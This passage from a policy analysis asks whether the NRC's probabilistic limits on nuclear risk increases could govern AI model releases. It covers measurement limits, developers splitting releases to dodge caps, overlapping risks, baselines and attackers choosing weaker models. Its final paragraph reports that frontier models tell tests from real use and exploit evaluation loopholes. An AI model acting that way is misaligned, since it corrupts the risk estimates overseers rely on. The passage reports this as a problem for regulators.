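A shared record of risk increases would be useful even if many entries were in words rather than numbers. For each release, it could cover what new help the model gives an attacker, which other models offer the same help, which safeguards the developer promised and what happened after the release. Public databases of AI incidents already exist, but Ziosi and colleagues note that reporting is voluntary and that the databases don't fit together well. Jackson and colleagues call for institutions that can maintain risk models over time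 and for tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more detail than others. Tiered disclosure would help here because competitors and attackers should not be able to read the full record.

### What depends on a mature PRA, a stable design and a licensing authority

The NRC's rule sets a fixed boundary at 10⁻⁶, doesn't require calculating total risk for increases below it, and lets decreases in risk offset increases. All three features depend on a model that can measure small differences in risk. The nuclear industry took decades to develop such models, and their results are still only approximate near 10⁻⁶. An AI regulator's estimates would not be precise enough to support the same boundary.

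The NRC also relies on the plant staying much the same between approved changes. Engineers can divide the plant into pumps, valves and cables, estimate how often each fails and combine the results. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that nobody can yet divide a neural network this way. Its decision processes are opaque, and developers often alter them through further training. The researchers compare assessing a neural network to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running, so an estimate of base risk might be out of date before the next release.

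Finally, the NRC can refuse a request, impose conditions and order a plant to shut down. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how governments could acquire some of this power over AI. At first, companies would have to notify the government before training a frontier model. Later, they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need a regulator's approval to train. The paper argues that the burden would be small because companies already assess risk when they plan expensive training. That may be true of sharing an existing assessment, but proving that total risk is below a limit would be much harder. Kee and Johnson estimate that an earthquake PRA for a nuclear plant costs millions of dollars.

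### Large steps and overlapping risks

The NRC chose small limits on added risk partly to allow time to monitor each change before the next. An AI release can add much more risk at once. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with an AI system's help. If this means 0.01 percentage points, the increase is 10⁻⁴, which would use up the entire sector limit in the example above and is ten times the largest increase the rule would normally allow.

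The rule would reject such a release even if the sector's base risk were close to zero. Developers would object that it ignores the benefits, which could be far greater than the savings from testing a valve less often. They would also have a reason to split a large release into many small updates that each stayed below 10⁻⁶. For an increase of 10⁻⁴, this would take more than 100 updates. The regulator would therefore need rules for combining related releases and, unlike the NRC, would have to make combining them compulsory. It might also learn the size of an increase in risk too late, since Wisakanto and colleagues list sudden jumps in capability among the risks that are hard to estimate because they lack comparable history.

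Adding up the increases can also give the wrong total. Suppose all sixty releases in a year give the same help to the same attackers. The first adds 9×10⁻⁷, and the other 59 add almost nothing because the help is already available. The true increase is then about 9×10⁻⁷, but the sum is 5.4×10⁻⁵. In other cases, the sum is too low. One model might be good at planning an attack and another at carrying it out, so that together they allow something neither could do alone. Models trained in similar ways might also share a flaw, like two generators with the same bad batch of fuel.

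Reactor risks can overlap too, but a PRA describes which equipment depends on which. For AI, Wisakanto and colleagues warn that studying systems one at a time may not reveal what happens when they interact. A regulator would therefore need to estimate the risk from all the models together, rather than add up the figures developers submit, and repeat the estimate as models enter and leave use.

### Competitors and adversaries

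When a licensee calculates ΔCDF, it compares its plant with the plant that its own licence requires, so a careless owner elsewhere cannot make the increase look smaller. If an AI developer uses competitors' models as its baseline, the risk it adds looks smaller when those models are more dangerous. A fixed baseline would prevent this. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks typically compare it with information from internet searches.

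But a fixed baseline makes the overlap problem worse. If all sixty models give the same help, each appears to add 9×10⁻⁷ to the risk compared with an internet search, and the sum is sixty times too high. With competitors' models as the baseline, only the first release appears to add risk. That is correct if the models are perfect substitutes, but it hides part of the increase if they are not. Neither baseline gives the right total in every case, which is another reason to estimate the sector's risk directly.

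A limit for the whole sector would also make developers compete for shares of it. If the regulator approved releases in the order they arrived, the first 111 in the example would use almost all of the limit, and a company that delayed its release to improve its safeguards might find too little left. The regulator could instead give each of the ten developers a tenth of the limit, or 10⁻⁵. Each developer would then use up its share after eleven releases, in a little less than two years, and a new company would have no share unless the others gave up some of theirs.

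Unlike a flood, an attacker can look for the AI model with the weakest safeguards. A reactor PRA mostly avoids this difficulty. NRC guidance lists internal failures, floods, fires, earthquakes and high winds as the hazards typical of a PRA. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't include deliberate attack.

Suppose 100 people a year try to misuse model A, and 1 percent of them succeed. Its developer improves the safeguards and cuts the success rate to 0.1 percent. If the attackers keep using model A, the expected number of successes falls from one a year to one every ten years. If they all switch to model B, where 1 percent still succeed, it stays at one a year. In that case, a regulator that let model A's developer use the calculated decrease to offset a riskier release would allow total risk to rise.

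Existing methods for estimating cyber risk offer limited help with this. According to Jackson and colleagues, these methods were designed around human attackers whose characteristics stay relatively stable. The methods don't cover AI systems that act as attackers themselves, and they can't keep up with rapid changes in what AI makes possible.

An AI model may also behave differently because it is being assessed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves more safely in tests than in use, the estimate of its added risk will be too low. A shared record would not correct this, because several developers' estimates could be too low for the same reason.
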